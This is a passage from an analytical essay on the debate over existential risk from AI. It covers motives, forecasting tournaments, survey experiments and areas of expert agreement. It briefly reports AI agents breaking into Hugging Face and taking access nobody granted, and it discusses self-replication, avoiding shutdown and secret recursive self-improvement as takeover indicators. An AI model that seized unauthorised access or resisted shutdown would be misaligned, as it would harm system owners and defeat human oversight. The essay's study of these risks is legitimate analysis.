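Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, more bluntly calls existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted in Häggström 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). Häggström replies that if she is right, researchers should certainly work on something else. But he says somebody first has to show that the danger is imaginary, and arguments about motives can't show that.

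### What a speaker's motives can show

Suppose AI executives would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because the warnings impress investors. A sensible listener would then ignore the warnings, but would not treat the executives' motive as evidence against the danger. The listener would judge the risk from other evidence, which could support a 1% chance of catastrophe or a 50% chance.

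A speaker's motives therefore matter more the more we have to rely on their word. They matter a lot for Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research, because Anthropic made the measurement. Anyone can check I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines for gaps, as Thorstad did, so Good's motives hardly matter.

The promotional explanation also fits some speakers better than others. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, so neither was selling an employer's product, though they may still be wrong. Bender's complaint about expertise is harder to dismiss. Someone who trains language models may know a lot about whether the models will keep improving, but that gives them no special knowledge of how courts, armies and governments would respond to a dangerous system. A researcher's p(doom) combines both judgments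 in one number.

Scepticism can serve interests too. A company facing regulation benefits if lawmakers think the danger is science fiction, and Yann LeCun dismissed the danger for years while he worked for Meta, which was building such systems. Researchers who study bias in AI compete for grants and attention with those who study catastrophe. Häggström, who says his own work is mostly on the safety side, expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from people concerned with present harms. Having an interest in a claim doesn't refute it, since people have interests in both the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and the claim that it won't.

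Another explanation is that people in industrial societies like predicting doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation: modern war after 1918, and later nuclear weapons, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It concedes that we should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

The list is a reason to discount popular alarm, but it can't justify a probability near zero. A standard rule for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After five failed predictions, the rule gives a one in seven (14%) chance that the sixth comes true. A longer list would lower the figure, though it might contain weaker comparisons. Two of the five dangers, nuclear war and global warming, are still threats, and people may have reduced some of the others by taking the warnings seriously. The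 list also couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

### Whether alarm sped up the race

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says their warnings gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His example is a dispute in which Dario Amodei refused to let the American military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones that attack without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus suggests that hype was part of the reason Hegseth pushed so hard.

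This plausibly explains how the industry began, because the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted to make advanced AI safe. It is much less certain that alarm explains what governments did. Armed forces have obvious reasons to want software that writes code and finds weaknesses in computers, and would probably have wanted it even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Marcus also charges that alarmists oversold the technology, but he supports this with a list of AI failures from the summer of 2025, such as breaking the rules of chess, and these are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

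The warnings could be true even if Marcus is right about their effect. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that built one, and the physics in it was correct. Marcus would probably agree, since he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years is not long.

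### Testing the distraction claim

Talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms only if total attention stays about the same. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms and 20 on catastrophe. If catastrophe's share doubles to 40% of the same total, present harms lose 20 hours. If the alarm also leads parliament to double the total to 200 hours, present harms get 120 hours, up from 80. Häggström points out that either could happen, and cites a 2023 study in which Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after that spring's open letters about extinction. But ChatGPT had become famous a few months earlier, which would have increased interest in AI generally.

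An experiment can separate these causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online surveys in 2024 with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

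Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first survey, people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction claim. This result was borderline after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the larger third survey. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual 5% threshold. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

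This is good evidence against the third of El Louadi's effects, that fear of an apocalypse makes the public tolerate present harms. However, five headlines are far less exposure than months of coverage like that of September 2026, and the surveys measured opinions immediately after reading. They also don't test his other two effects. A person can worry a lot about two things at once, but a foundation can't give the same money to two projects, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. To find out whether talk of catastrophe changes funding or law, researchers would have to follow grants, bills and enforcement over several years and compare countries or agencies where the alarm was louder with those where it was quieter.

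The distinction between present and speculative dangers has also become less clear. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was a present harm, but it also bears on whether AI systems can gain power nobody gave them. Investigating it is therefore useful both to people concerned with present harms and to people concerned with future catastrophe.

### An eight-week argument between sceptics and believers

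If motives and hype explained most of the disagreement, careful people with little to gain should come closer to agreement after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, first in a 2022 tournament where specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough.

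The Forecasting Research Institute therefore arranged a smaller, more intensive discussion of AI in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

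| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, broadly defined | 30% | 40% |

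Persuasion explains little of even the small movement in the first two rows. The full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), notes that three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

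To raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in the dangerous world, would be just about enough.

The third row of the table shows that both groups accepted premise 1 of the catastrophe argument, since both thought AI would very probably overtake humans at most economically relevant work this century. Their disagreements correspond closely to premises 2 to 5. They differed on how long AI would take to go far beyond humans in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the premises are multiplied correctly, someone slightly more pessimistic about each of these four connected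 steps can end up far more pessimistic about the result.

Part of the gap also came from the strict definition of existential catastrophe. It required extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. The broader harms in the last row include the loss of half the human population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The groups were only ten percentage points apart on these harms and differed mainly on timing, with the concerned group expecting most of the danger before 2100.

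The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group less worried if it didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. To show why a useful question can have so little effect, they give the example of a sceptic with a 1% estimate who would raise it to 3.37% if some alarming event occurred and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Even after more than tripling, the estimate would still be far below 20%.

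METR's report on the Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly answer the question, because the agents took access that nobody had given them but made little effort to avoid being shut down.

The sceptics based their forecasts on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species extinct. The concerned group also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One commenter on the institute's post pointed out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, so the group's reliance on it here may not reflect a general preference. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign. It is, but superforecasters earned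 those records on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2100.

The two groups may also have dealt differently with what they didn't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die on which one side has a star, two don't, and three might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. A sceptic who counts only the well-established routes to catastrophe and a pessimist who counts every route that nobody has ruled out could give very different figures while knowing the same things.

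The twenty-two people were chosen because they disagreed, so their views don't show what experts in general believe. The concerned group also came largely from one social network. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers makes sense if they are well informed, but a group whose members all wait for one another will change slowly. Such stubbornness also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers from many fields who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

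Many sceptics in the AI project nevertheless considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still agree that governments should act.

### Where the arguments contradict each other

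In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in statements about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break the statements down into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same subject and asked whether one person could consistently accept both conclusions.

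On existential risk, the two sides contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on AI's effect on human relationships. So in the last two debates, opponents were mostly addressing different points. In a typical example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that, but doubted that a relationship with an AI was as valuable as one with a person.

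Some of the remaining 18% of pairs on existential risk may only sound opposed. For example, one view may be that language models will never become superintelligent, and the other that nobody could control a superintelligence.

In real disagreements about existential risk, 40% of the underlying conflicts were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. Conflicts over current facts were half as common as their share of the premises would suggest. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep up with AI and whether people would get a second chance after a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to improve with it, much as spam filters did. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to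 a perpetual motion machine, and argues that a single failure could be irreversible.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk come from only 193 conclusions, by guests whom one host chose. Three-quarters of the arguments left at least one premise unstated, so the language models had to infer it. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check didn't cover the harder judgement of whether two arguments conflict. The finding about values may also not extend to critics who call the whole subject a distraction, because their disagreement with the doomsayers is partly about values, specifically whose suffering should come first.

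Koçak and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute used different methods, and both found that the disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop and what effects it will have. Evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, though perhaps not soon.

### What the authors of AI 2027 and their critics agree on

In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, had brought them together and written the first draft. The statement lists eleven points of agreement, most of which depend on the idea of "strong AGI",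 meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI is a normal technology until it arrives, and wouldn't be if it arrived within ten years | Whether it probably will |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much that shows about real work |
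| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether this will take five to ten years to fix, or much longer |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and tests will miss some failures | Whether other controls would work on superhuman systems |
| Authority | Current AI must not control critical systems on its own | Whether people could safely hand over more later |

They also agree on outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

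The benchmark prediction has held up well. The statement even included ARC-AGI-3, and less than a year later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with OpenAI's own settings. Both sides had expected such results, so the score can't show which of them is right about the longer term. Their shared prediction that AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 looks weaker. If specialists confirm the mathematical proofs that AI companies announced in 2026, both sides may have been too cautious, although people had posed those problems long before.

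Informed people disagree mainly about what limits AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system has to learn from the real world, which takes time. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, with median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The AI Futures Project calls the disagreement "paradigmatic", because it expects self-improving AI to overcome most of the obstacles its critics describe.

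A footnote in the statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". Companies could automate their research without telling anyone, so outsiders might miss the event that would do most to change the sceptics' minds. Both sides call a secret intelligence explosion dangerous and want governments to watch for one.
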